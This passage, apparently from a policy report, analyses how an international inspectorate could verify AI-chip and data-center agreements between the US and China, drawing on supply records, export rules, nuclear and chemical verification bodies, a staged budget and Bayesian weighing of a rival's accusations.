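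Most of the 3.36 million are probably in ordinary use. Epoch AI thinks smaller cloud companies may own the majority of the Nvidia chips it could not assign. Others belong to national AI projects, which made up 15% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025, and Tesla alone reported 120,000 H100-equivalents. The figure may also be too high. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that until mid-April 2026 the data set did not subtract Oracle's chips properly, which inflated the "Other" category by about a million H100-equivalents. If Koopmanschap and Barten took their figures before the correction, that error accounts for almost a third of the 3.36 million.

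Smuggling can make a country's total too low. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Its original total for China left them out, and it added them as a separate category at the end of April. It thinks most of them passed through server assemblers and smaller Asian cloud companies, so they were probably counted under "Other" before then.

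Koopmanschap and Barten's rough limit of a million chips on the largest hidden cluster assumes that a violator would use chips with no known owner. But a government could order a well-known company to move some of its chips to a secret site without changing the ownership count. For an accusation against China, the more relevant stock is about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at the median, made up of the smuggled chips and the 1.12 million that Epoch AI attributes to unnamed Chinese owners. Most of these are presumably in ordinary data centers too, but the ownership count cannot be used to find the exceptions.

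### How Huawei bought chips from TSMC

In the case that matters most, access to TSMC's records would not have been enough, because they listed the wrong customer. The United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019, and rules it tightened in 2020 barred TSMC from making Huawei's chips. According to the Reuters account in TechSpot's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine over chip*, Huawei then gave its designs to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which passed them to TSMC as its own. Sophgo had ties to Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency-mining machines, so a large order for processors would not have looked strange.

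In October 2024 an outside firm, TechInsights, took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B and found a processor die that TSMC had made. Earlier reports had said SMIC made it, so anyone using Ascend sales to estimate Chinese manufacturing was counting chips made in Taiwan as Chinese output. PhoneArena's *U.S. will blacklist company whose TSMC chip was discovered* reports that TechInsights told TSMC, which informed the US Commerce Department, matched the die to Sophgo's design and stopped shipments. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* reports that Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei and sent TSMC a report to support its denial. The US government blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025.

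Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* cites officials who told the think tank CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend 910 dies and that Huawei had all of them. Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025) puts the number at nearly 3 million. A 910C uses two dies, so these totals would be enough for 1 to 1.5 million 910Cs, or about 0.8 to 1.2 million H100-equivalents, if Huawei lost none in assembly. In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more, since American rules allow penalties of up to twice the value of the illegal sales.

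TSMC's count of its wafers was presumably correct. An inspectorate that relied on it would have recorded the right number of dies but listed them all under Sophgo. It could have caught the fraud by asking Sophgo to show where two or three million processors were, since a company that bought that many should have installed them in machines, sold them to customers or stored them. Inspectors should therefore treat a buyer's name on an order as an unverified claim and physically check large or unfamiliar buyers.

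American regulators tried to fix the problem by shifting the burden of proof. Since January 2025, chip factories have had to presume that a large advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless they have good grounds to think otherwise. Washington narrowed those grounds in November 2026. Factories and packagers now need a license to ship certain advanced chips unless the designer has "approved" or "authorized" status, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The check helps only while the factories are outside China. Even then, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says it cannot guarantee that its chips don't end up* reports TSMC's admission that some of its chips may still reach China.

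### The American rule on overseas data centers

The same rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, will create records that no government held before. A Chinese company can rent American chips in Malaysia without any chip crossing China's border, and until now nobody had to write down who was renting. Under the rule, a supplier needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that gives companies with Chinese headquarters or parents more than a set amount of computing. (It also covers Macau and other countries under American arms embargoes.)

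The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its arithmetic. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that this equals about 750 H100s. Such a cluster would draw less than a megawatt, far too little for satellites to detect. At full rated speed, it could perform 10^24 operations in about 16 days. Suppliers must add up computing across data centers that work together, so splitting a cluster between two linked sites does not avoid the rule.

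Regulators expect suppliers to find out and record how a data center checks its customers, including for Chinese ownership, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns clients that a supplier must assume the worst if the data center won't provide this information. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licenses as well, though buyers there with American headquarters are exempt, but only if the government receives regular reports. Data centers already serving Chinese companies have 90 days to get a license, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so the first wave of applications should arrive by mid-February 2027.

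An inspectorate checking a tip about a Chinese run in Malaysia would want to see these files. They would be little help in finding a hidden site in China, and no help in finding one in the United States, because domestic chip sales aren't exports.

The files also may not be independent evidence, because they go to, or are open to, the government most likely to accuse China. If Washington built a tip on a license application, the same application could not corroborate it. Before looking at any licensing data, the inspectorate should ask the accuser whether the tip rests on it. Records from the host country would be more independent. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister plans to make data centers disclose their imports of AI processors and their power use, and those disclosures would not have to pass through Washington first.

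### Why the holders might refuse

Every chokepoint named so far is in the United States or in a country that depends on it for defense, so Beijing could fairly question a finding based on Taiwanese and Dutch supply records. But these records are a better check on the United States than on China. Nearly all the AI chips in American data centers contain dies or packaging from TSMC and memory from the three big suppliers, so if Washington hid a large cluster, the parts would appear in Taiwanese and Korean records. China would therefore gain more than it might expect if the companies disclosed their records on both countries, though Washington could press them not to.

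Routine reporting could limit that pressure. If TSMC and the memory makers sent the inspectorate the same kinds of totals for every chip designer each quarter, nobody could release only the records that embarrassed China. The companies could provide detailed records on a particular buyer only after a tip named it.

Taiwan also poses a legal problem, because Beijing would not sign a treaty that treated it as a state. The IAEA has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Taiwan isn't a member, but the agency still inspects its nuclear plants under older agreements that involve the United States, and describes its relations with the authorities there as non-governmental. An AI inspectorate could sign a contract directly with TSMC.

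The companies themselves object that customer data are valuable. Nvidia would not want AMD to learn its packaging orders, and an inspectorate with Chinese and American staff might leak to both countries' chip industries. In 2021, when the US Commerce Department asked chipmakers for information about their inventories and customers, TSMC replied but said it had disclosed nothing specific to any customer. An inspectorate would probably get the same answer unless national law compelled more. It might learn more by placing an accountant inside the company to answer narrow questions, such as whether a named buyer had received more than 10,000 chips since 2024, without taking any documents away.

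Governments also have to think about retaliation. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese group Wingtech, makes simple chips for cars and appliances. In September 2025 the Dutch government took powers to overrule Nexperia's management, saying it feared that the company's technology and production would leave Europe, and an Amsterdam court suspended the Chinese chief executive. China responded by barring exports from Nexperia's plant in China, which finished about 70% of the chips the company made in Europe. Within weeks, carmakers warned of stoppages, and Honda cut production in North America. The Dutch government suspended its order in November, after China had begun to allow some shipments.

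Taking control of a company is a much stronger step than handing over a sales ledger, so the dispute is poor evidence of how China would react to a request for records. But it shows how quickly Beijing can hurt a small country through cheap parts that had drawn little attention. The threat remains. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington went ahead with the November rule. A state that reported to an inspectorate China had joined would at least have a better defense than one that reported to Washington.

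### China's chokepoints and the growing blind spot

China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in the powerful magnets inside motors, hard disks and chipmaking machines. In April 2025 it began to require export licenses for seven of them and for magnets that contain them. By June companies were complaining to the Financial Times that Chinese officials wanted production details and customer lists. Wider controls announced in October 2025 would have covered foreign goods with even traces of Chinese rare earths and required a separate review for those used in advanced chips. Beijing shelved these controls under a truce that now runs to January 10, 2027.

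Chinese officials could learn from such applications roughly how many machines a Dutch or Japanese toolmaker planned to build, and sometimes for whom, but very little about which American buildings hold AI chips. The files matter more as something to trade. If the Netherlands and Taiwan had to open their supply records, China could open its licensing files in return, and the arrangement would look less like a Western audit of China.

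The more serious problem is that China is moving its chip production out of foreign companies' sight. Epoch AI expects the Ascend 950, Huawei's flagship for 2026, to depend far more on Chinese factories than the 910C did. The 950 also uses memory of Huawei's own design. Foreign companies' records could account for a good part of Huawei's output in 2025, but they will cover much less from now on. An inspectorate would have to rely on SMIC and Huawei to count the chips it most wants to track.

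ASML's maintenance records would still give some idea of what SMIC can produce, as long as Chinese factories run on Dutch machines and Dutch engineers can visit them. American policy works against this. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and an analyst quoted by CNA calls it a likely red line for Beijing. The restrictions may be worthwhile for other reasons, but an inspectorate would lose information, because each machine ASML does not sell is one fewer that anyone outside China knows about.

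Records of chips already sold exist and only need to be kept. American export rules require companies to keep theirs for five years. The first H100s went on sale in late 2022, so sellers could begin discarding those records in late 2027, possibly before an inspectorate exists to request them.

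## Building the inspectorate's own analysts and data sources

An inspectorate without its own analysts could not check supply records or tips, and could only repeat an accusation or ignore it. Assembling the staff and equipment would take years, so its designers have to decide what to build first.

The inspectorate would first need a database listing every declared site with its address, owner, chips and power supply. Everything else depends on this list, because an analyst who sees a row of cooling towers has to know whether somebody has already declared the building. Analysts could also use it to catch some false declarations without outside evidence, such as one that reports more chips than the site's power connection could run.

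The inspectorate would next need analysts to read permits, company accounts, trade statistics and the supply records held by firms such as TSMC. These analysts would find most of the places worth photographing.

The next source is purchased satellite images. Resellers charge roughly $30 per square kilometer for a new image with 30-centimeter resolution, usually with a minimum order of 100 square kilometers, so checking one address costs about $3,000. At that price, photographing all of China once would cost almost $290 million. Bulk discounts and coarser images would lower the cost, but the inspectorate would still mostly buy images of places that a document or a tip had already identified.

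Laboratories that can identify a chip come next, because they need samples. Field teams come last, because they can enter a site only once the treaty gives them the right, and they need the earlier work to know what a normal site looks like. But the inspectorate should start recruiting and training them early.

### Three bodies that built their own capacity

Before 1991 the IAEA mainly checked what governments had declared. *Intel Inside* (Hibbs 2012) describes how the discovery of Iraq's secret program led the agency to rely more on information from outside its own inspections, most of it from open sources. In 1999 an American company launched the first commercial satellite to take pictures with one-meter resolution, and the agency set up an imagery laboratory within a few years. Its imagery and open-source teams probably employ a few dozen people, in a safeguards department of roughly 900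 staff and contractors that spends about €150 million a year.

A small team can be enough to refute a powerful state's accusation. In early 2003 the United States gave the IAEA documents that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. The agency's staff compared the documents' format and signatures with those of genuine letters from Niger's government, and in March the agency told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic.

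If the agency doubts something in a public database, Hibbs explains, it can ask the people who run it. A secret photograph from a government is harder to authenticate, because the government will usually have reduced its quality before handing it over. An AI inspectorate would have the same trouble with an American or Chinese spy-satellite image, and having its own picture of the same address would help more than expertise in examining the accuser's image.

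The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) saves money by accrediting existing national laboratories, about 30 in some 20 countries, instead of doing all the analysis itself. To join, a laboratory must do well in three consecutive tests, identifying chemicals in unknown samples, and it must keep passing to stay on the list. When inspectors collect a real sample, the OPCW sends portions to at least two of these laboratories, along with control samples to check for mistakes.

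The OPCW approved its first laboratories in late 1998, about a year and a half after its treaty took effect. Approving laboratories to test blood and urine samples took longer, roughly six years from the first practice rounds to the first approvals in 2016. The organisation's new laboratory and training center, which opened in 2023, cost about €34 million.

An AI inspectorate could copy this system. A chip laboratory would open a processor, photograph its layers and identify its maker and manufacturing process, as TechInsights did when it found a TSMC die inside Huawei's Ascend 910B. The inspectorate could test candidate laboratories by sending them unmarked dies from known factories. Commercial firms and universities already have the equipment, so setting this up would probably take closer to the OPCW's first year and a half than the six years. In a disputed case, no laboratory belonging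 to the accuser or the accused should handle the samples.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) built the most ambitious of the three systems. Its sensors monitor the ground, the oceans and the air for waves from nuclear explosions, and some sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. Since 1997 it has completed 307 of 337 planned stations, at a cost of around $1 billion. It has about 300 staff and spends about $130 million a year. All member states can get the raw data, so a government that distrusts the organization's analysts can do its own analysis.

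| Body | What it built | Staff | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Imagery and open-source teams | Probably a few dozen | Part of a safeguards budget of about €150 million a year | About ten years from the discovery in Iraq to an imagery laboratory |
| OPCW | A network of about 30 accredited laboratories | The laboratories employ their own | About €34 million for its own center; governments fund most of the rest | About 18 months to the first approvals |
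| CTBTO | A worldwide sensor network with shared data | About 300 | About $1 billion to build; about $130 million a year for the whole organization | 29 years so far, with 30 stations still to finish |

### The charge that China held a secret nuclear test

A dispute in February 2026 showed what such a network can contribute when one great power accuses another. On February 6, Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had secretly carried out nuclear explosive tests, including one on June 22, 2020. He also said China was preparing tests with yields equivalent to hundreds of tons of TNT.

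DiNanno said China had hidden its tests by decoupling, or setting off the device in a large underground cavity that muffles the shaking. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, notes that the United States had never before directly accused China of violating the test-ban treaty. In 2019 it had only expressed concerns about activity at Lop Nur, China's test site in Xinjiang. The timing gave listeners a reason to suspect the accuser. President Trump had said in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned that announcement immediately before bringing up the alleged Chinese tests.

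The CTBTO (2026) replied the same day that its network could detect explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, and that it had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test on the date in question. Further analysis had not changed that conclusion. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), the Chinese ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, cited this statement on February 11 when he rejected the American charge. A ministry spokesman called the charge a pretext for American tests.

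Li's argument was weak. The CTBTO had said that it could reliably detect tests above 500 tonnes, but DiNanno alleged that China had made its test look much smaller. The network would probably have found no clear sign of such a test whether or not it had taken place.

On February 17 Washington released more evidence. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, described a magnitude 2.75 event recorded by a station in Kazakhstan about 450 miles away. Yeaw saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion, a singular explosion". The same day, the CTBTO (2026) said its network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at 9:18 a.m. Universal Time. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and it could not confidently assess their cause from the data alone.

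The CTBTO's two statements are compatible, since an event can be real but too small to look like a nuclear test. But anyone who read only the earlier statement could easily have concluded that nothing had happened. When a reporter raised the two events on February 25, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman again called the accusation "unsubstantiated and entirely groundless" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on February 25, 2026*, 2026).

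### What outsiders could and could not establish

NORSAR, an independent Norwegian foundation that monitors for nuclear tests, examined the same signal and found that its compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves, as Liang reports. Explosions often produce that pattern because they push outward in every direction, while earthquakes involve rock sliding along a fault. But some natural earthquakes look similar, especially when only one good station has recorded them. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the American claim.

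The size of the event doesn't settle the question either. Seismologists often use this formula for explosions in hard rock:

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

At magnitude 2.75, it gives a yield of about 5 tons, although it is less reliable for events this small. If a cavity muffled the explosion, the true yield would be higher. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies, which put the reduction at a factor of 20 to 40 in rock, and at 70 for the most effective decoupling on record, in salt. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) gives a factor of 5 to 10 for long, tunnel-like cavities.

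| If the event was an explosion in... | Reduction in apparent yield | Implied true yield |
|---|---|---|
| solid rock, with no cavity | none | about 5 tons |
| a tunnel-shaped cavity | 5 to 10 times | about 25 to 55 tons |
| a large cavity in rock | 20 to 40 times | about 110 to 220 tons |
| a large cavity in salt | up to 70 times | up to about 380 tons |

So an explosion of the size Washington described could have produced this signal, as could a much smaller one or no nuclear explosion at all. Experts also disagree about which row applies to Lop Nur. Liang says China's past tests there were in granite or other rock. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, consider the site suited to decoupling because it is built into a salt lake.

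Rodgers and Bermudez compared commercial satellite images of the northern tunnel area from March 26 and June 25, 2020, and saw no significant change. The explosion could have happened elsewhere at the site, or in those tunnels without marking the surface. The three-month gap between the images shows the value of collecting them regularly, before anyone makes an accusation.

The location is uncertain too. The CTBTO's published positions for the two events are about 59 kilometers apart, and each is roughly 100 kilometers from where seismologists placed China's last underground tests in the 1990s. That seems to count against the American account, but the estimated location of such a weak signal could be far off, and NORSAR also cautioned that it could not locate the source precisely.

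Inspectors on the ground might have settled some of this, but the treaty allows on-site inspections only once it is in force, and nine more countries, including China and the United States, have to ratify it first. Even then, the treaty limits an inspection area to 1,000 square kilometers and 50 kilometers across in any direction, so a single inspection could not have covered both published positions. Inspectors arriving in 2026 would also have been too late for some of the best evidence, because argon-37, a radioactive gas that an underground nuclear explosion creates in the surrounding rock, decays by half every 35 days.

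*Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish research institute PISM, adds two cases. In 1997 the CIA initially mistook an earthquake for a Russian nuclear test. In 2020 the US State Department reported that China had blocked the CTBTO's access to data from sensors on Chinese territory. Withholding data from the nearest sensors makes an accusation harder to prove or refute.

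The institute thinks American agencies probably have high confidence in their conclusion, because members of Congress with access to the secret assessments have not disputed them. This is weak support, since legislators often stay silent about classified material and the analysis they see comes from the agencies themselves.

Even perfect evidence from the tunnel might have left room for argument, because some permitted experiments come close to producing a chain reaction. Rodgers and Bermudez say the treaty does not define a nuclear test, though Liang reports that its negotiators all understood it to ban any self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction. A company might similarly claim that two linked training runs were separate, so drafters of an AI agreement could reduce the problem by defining a single run in the text.

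### Publishing a detection floor

A detection floor is the smallest violation that a monitoring system can reliably find. The CTBTO described its own floor in a way that left it open to misuse. In October 2025 it said its network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet" (CTBTO, 2025). Four months later it explained that this applied above 500 tonnes. By April 2026 its head, Robert Floyd, had conceded that it was "way less confident" below that level, according to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet.

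An AI inspectorate should publish the size of the smallest site it can reliably detect before the first accusation, and repeat it whenever it reports that it found nothing. If a tip alleged an undisguised 20-megawatt data center, clear images that showed no large cooling equipment would be good evidence that the tip was false. If it alleged 500 chips in an office building, the same images would be almost no evidence either way, and the inspectorate should say that it could not have seen the site.

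The detection floor can also vary by location. Seismologists can use recordings of past explosions at known test sites as templates for recognising new ones. Liang cites a 2020 estimate that this could let the network detect explosions of a few tons or less at such sites. An inspectorate could build its own templates by photographing declared data centers of many sizes and designs, including those with the roofed substations that Chinese operators favor. This would give it a better idea of what small or unusual sites look like.

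Detecting weaker events creates more work for analysts. Kitov used templates to search the CTBTO's data for June 21 to 23, 2020, across a wide area of western China, where he estimates that the organization's catalog is complete only above about magnitude 4. His search found 30 possible events, including 12 on June 22. The official catalog had only one, which was too strong to be the alleged test. Twenty of the 30 fell between 6 a.m. and 3 p.m., which Kitov takes as a hint that most of the events came from open-pit mining and other industrial activity.

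No analyst had reviewed Kitov's 30 candidates, so they don't confirm or refute the American claim, but they show what the CTBTO would have to examine if it reported everything its sensors could pick up. An inspectorate that tried to find one-megawatt AI sites would similarly have to examine hotels and supermarkets.

A government can also run experiments to learn how small an event it can detect. On September 30, 2026, the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its detection of small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, reports that the explosion imitated a decoupled test of the kind China allegedly conducts. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that similar experiments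 between 2021 and 2023 may explain why American officials became more definite about a signal from 2020. If so, nobody else could examine the officials' reason for the change.

An inspectorate could run this kind of trial and share the results with every member. It could ask a member state to set up a five-megawatt cluster at an address known only to a few officials, and see whether the inspectorate's analysts found it. Several trials at different sizes would establish the smallest hidden site the analysts can detect, which nobody knows yet.

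An AI inspectorate should also copy, at least in part, the CTBTO's practice of sharing its data. NORSAR and Kitov could test the American claim only because outsiders could get the recordings. The inspectorate could share its satellite images in the same way, but if it published exactly where and when it had looked, a violator would learn where to hide. It could not share supply records, because they contain commercial secrets.

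### What Epoch AI's catalog shows about open-source work

Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers project is the closest thing to an inspectorate's open-source unit. Its analysts start with documents, then turn to satellite images. They recheck each site as construction proceeds, so they can usually tell when each building opened and how large it is.

In the edition of its catalog that Koopmanschap and Barten quote, Epoch AI had located about 15% of the world's frontier chips, or three million. It knew who owned more than 12 million others, but not which buildings they were in. The catalog has since grown and closed some of this gap. Most of the chips it has not located belong to companies that could be required to disclose where they are.

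An inspectorate with declarations would therefore start far ahead of Epoch AI, and its analysts could concentrate on the chips and buildings that did not match. That is the main reason to build the database before buying many images.

Other gaps would remain, because the catalog covers only large and visible sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, and the estimate probably misses private company sites and Chinese ones. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts. Most of these do ordinary computing, but an analyst cannot rule one out as a hiding place without looking at it.

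American permits are more often public than Chinese ones, so an inspectorate that copied Epoch AI's methods could confirm Chinese tips about American sites more often than American tips about Chinese sites. It could correct for this by requiring both countries to supply the same planning and electricity records.

Better outside monitoring would still not reveal what a data center was computing. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes cooperative checks for that purpose, in which the accused helps show that it has complied. These would need special monitoring hardware inside data centers and a jointly verified data center that could analyze the results without exposing secrets. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-center computing are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort. Until then, the inspectorate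 could often say whether a site existed, but much less often whether a forbidden run had taken place there.

### How independence can fail

An inspectorate that employs analysts and buys images can still depend on the states it watches, because governments often lend specialists to international bodies while continuing to pay them. The IAEA calls these specialists cost-free experts. An AI inspectorate would be tempted to borrow many of its experts, because the people who understand AI chips mostly work for a few companies, governments and universities, and earn far more than international officials.

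An analyst borrowed from a government ministry may expect to return to it, which gives them a reason to pass it secrets or soften findings it would dislike. Accused states also complain about inspectors' nationality, however the inspectors behave. The inspectorate could pay its core analysts itself, bar them from returning to an intelligence agency for some years, and have two people from different countries assess every tip separately. Borrowed specialists could still train staff and build software.

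Satellite images have a similar weakness, because governments can restrict access to them. Rodgers and Bermudez used images from Vantor, an American company, and American licenses allow Washington to restrict what such companies collect or sell. During the war in Afghanistan in 2001, the US government bought exclusive rights to one company's pictures of the country. In March 2025 it temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial images that it had been providing. Beijing has at least as much control over the Chinese company that runs the Jilin-1 satellites.

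The inspectorate could keep contracts with satellite image companies in at least three jurisdictions, such as the United States, China and France, and buy images of each important site from companies in two of them. If the Chinese and American images of a building agreed, neither government could easily claim that its rival had altered the evidence. Buying images on a fixed schedule would also keep the vendor, and perhaps its government, from learning which site a new tip had named.

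Governments can also control an inspectorate through its funding. Under the current scale, the United States and China together pay about 42% of the United Nations' regular budget, and they would presumably pay the whole budget of a two-party inspectorate. In 2001 the United States stopped paying its share of the CTBTO's work on on-site inspections but continued to support the sensor network. A government could similarly fund an AI inspectorate's satellite images but refuse to pay for its field teams. This would be harder if members paid several years in advance into a budget they could not earmark.

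### A staged plan

The budget below takes its unit prices from existing bodies and commercial price lists. The IAEA's safeguards spending is about €167,000 per staff member, which the table converts to dollars and rounds up to $200,000. Photographing between 335 and 1,325 sites four times a year at $3,000 an image costs between $4 million and $16 million. The staff numbers are a judgment about what a small two-country body might need.

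| Stage | When | Staff | Yearly cost | One-off cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations database | Before the agreement starts | 20 | $4 million | Software and secure buildings, not estimated |
| Open-source and trade analysts | Year 1 | 30 | $6 million | None |
| Satellite images and analysts | Years 1 to 2 | 15 | $7 million to $19 million | None |
| Accredited chip laboratories | Years 2 to 3 | 5 | $1 million, plus fees for each test | Up to $39 million if it builds its own center, as the OPCW did |
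| Field teams | Hired in year 1, ready by year 3 | 60 | $12 million, plus travel | About $10 million for a full rehearsal |
| Total | | 130 | $30 million to $42 million | About $50 million |

The rehearsal price comes from a mock inspection that the CTBTO held in Jordan in 2014, which involved about 150 tonnes of equipment. Searching a building should need much less equipment. The total leaves out any payments to TSMC or the memory makers for their records, and monitoring equipment inside declared data centers, which could cost far more than everything in the table.

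A body that could check most tips about visible sites would cost about a third as much per year as the CTBTO. A yearly fee of $2 on each of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's count would raise about $40 million and make the inspectorate less dependent on government contributions.

The timing is harder to fix than the cost, because the search for older chips is most urgent in the first year, when the plan gives the inspectorate only a database and some new staff. The test-ban treaty offers a precedent for starting early. Its signatories created a preparatory commission, the CTBTO, in 1996, and it has built and run its monitoring network ever since without waiting for the treaty to take effect. Washington and Beijing could pay for a joint team to start collecting images and preserving sales records while they are still negotiating the limits.

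## Calculating how far to believe a rival's tip

Even an inspectorate with good analysts would receive tips that it could not check at once, and it would have to decide how likely each one was to be true. The calculation takes one line, but it depends on how often a rival would make the accusation when there was nothing to find, and that is hard to estimate.

### From prior to posterior

The prior probability of a violation is how likely it seemed before a tip arrived, and the posterior probability is how likely it seems afterwards. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, connects them:

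posterior = (prior × true-report rate) ÷ (prior × true-report rate + (1 − prior) × false-report rate)

The true-report rate is the chance that the accuser sends a tip if there is a violation. The false-report rate is the chance that it sends one if there is none.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an undeclared Chinese training site in any one year is 5%. Suppose also that Washington would report a violation 60% of the time if there was one and 20% of the time if there was none. In 1,000 such years, 50 would contain a violation, and Washington would report 30 of them. It would also send false tips in 190 of the other 950 years. Only 30 of the 220 tips would be true, so a tip would raise the probability of a violation from 5% to about 14% and would still probably be false.

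If Washington made false charges only 2% of the time, there would be 19 false tips instead of 190, and 30 of the 49 tips, or about 61%, would be true.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a tip is if there is a violation than if there is none. It is 3 in the first example (60 ÷ 20) and 30 in the second (60 ÷ 2). Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 19 by these ratios gives posterior odds of 3 to 19 and 30 to 19 respectively.

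Better American intelligence would raise the posterior much less than fewer false charges would. If Washington found and reported every violation but still made false charges 20% of the time, the posterior would rise only from 14% to 21%. The table keeps the true-report rate at 60% and varies the prior and the false-charge rate.

| Prior | False-report rate 20% | False-report rate 5% | False-report rate 2% |
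|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 11% | 23% |
| 5% | 14% | 39% | 61% |
| 20% | 43% | 75% | 88% |

The prior should come from what the inspectorate knew without the accuser's help, such as gaps in the accused state's chip accounts. If Washington's earlier briefings helped set the prior, the inspectorate would count some of the same evidence twice when it weighed a new American tip.

If a false accuser would choose buildings at random, the posterior is still 14% when the tip names a particular warehouse. The chance that this warehouse hides a data center is far below 5%, but the chance that a false accuser would name it is also very small, and the two small numbers cancel. In practice, a false accuser would choose more carefully, so the inspectorate should ask whether the accuser would like to see inside the named building.

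### What makes false charges rare

A false accusation can be an honest mistake or a lie. An accuser's past detections, once there are some to check, are the best guide to how often it makes mistakes. How likely it is to lie depends on what it stands to gain and lose by lying.

Let *g* be what a state gains from a false charge, *r* what it loses if somebody exposes the lie, and *q* the probability of exposure. On average the lie gains *g* and costs *q* × *r*, so a state that weighs the two will not lie when

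q × r > g

The gain might be a visit to a sensitive site, a rival's embarrassment or an excuse to leave the agreement. The loss might be a formal penalty, or the inspectorate's disbelief the next time the state makes a true accusation. The formula assumes that the liar keeps its gain after the lie is exposed. That seems right for anything its nationals saw during a visit, but less so for a diplomatic victory that exposure would reverse.

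Suppose that in the first example lies account for 18 percentage points of the 20% false-report rate and mistakes for the other two. If the inspectorate could remove the incentive to lie, the rate would fall to 2% and the posterior would rise from 14% to 61%, without any new evidence about the site.

*r* depends largely on whether the accusing state expects to make more accusations, because its credibility is useful only if it does. A government that plans to leave the agreement has little to lose from a false accusation, so the inspectorate should trust a state's tips less when its officials are openly looking for a way out.

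Raising *r* can also discourage honest reports, because an accuser with incomplete evidence may keep quiet if it expects punishment for being wrong. If heavy penalties cut the true-report rate from 60% to 30%, with false reports at 2%, the posterior would fall from 61% to 44%, and the inspectorate would receive reports of half as many violations. It should therefore penalise only charges that the accuser knew to be false, although this makes lies harder to expose.

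### Why an empty building does not expose a lie

To expose a lie, inspectors have to reach the site, establish that the charge was false and show that the accuser knew it was false. If they managed these steps 80%, 50% and 25% of the time, *q* would be 10%, and the accuser would gain by lying unless *r* was more than ten times *g*.

Finding no servers at a site is weak evidence of innocence if the operator had time to remove them. Suppose inspectors enter the refrigerated warehouse and find frozen food. It may always have been an ordinary warehouse, or its operator may have moved 2,500 servers out by truck the week before. If a guilty operator could clear the building in time in 30% of cases, finding no servers would lower the probability of a violation from 61% to 32%. If the operator had more time and could clear it in 90% of cases, the probability would fall only to 59%.

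An analyst who assumes that the accused always hides things perfectly will learn nothing from an empty building. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes American thinking about Iraq this way. In 1997, 1999 and 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was still pursuing weapons of mass destruction. They relied almost entirely on presumption, because they expected Iraq to hide its programs well enough to leave little direct evidence. Iraq had suspended those programs by 1996.

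The presumption had some basis. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear program before the 1991 Gulf War and most of its biological program for years afterwards, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel. But as long as analysts held to the presumption, no inspection could have cleared Iraq or shown that an accuser was wrong.

Even if inspectors refute a charge, the accuser can say it made a mistake. In 2003 the IAEA exposed the Niger documents as forgeries. That showed that somebody had lied, but not that the government that handed them over knew they were forged.

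### Statements that nobody can check

Some tips would be bare statements, such as "that building holds 20,000 H100-equivalents". Economists call a statement cheap talk when it costs the sender nothing and the receiver cannot check it directly. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard model. A sender knows the value of some quantity and sends a message about it to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. Their interests differ somewhat, and both know by how much.

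In an equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing only its own behavior. Sobel and Crawford found that in every equilibrium the sender in effect reports only a range that contains the quantity. The closer the two sides' interests, the more the receiver can learn.

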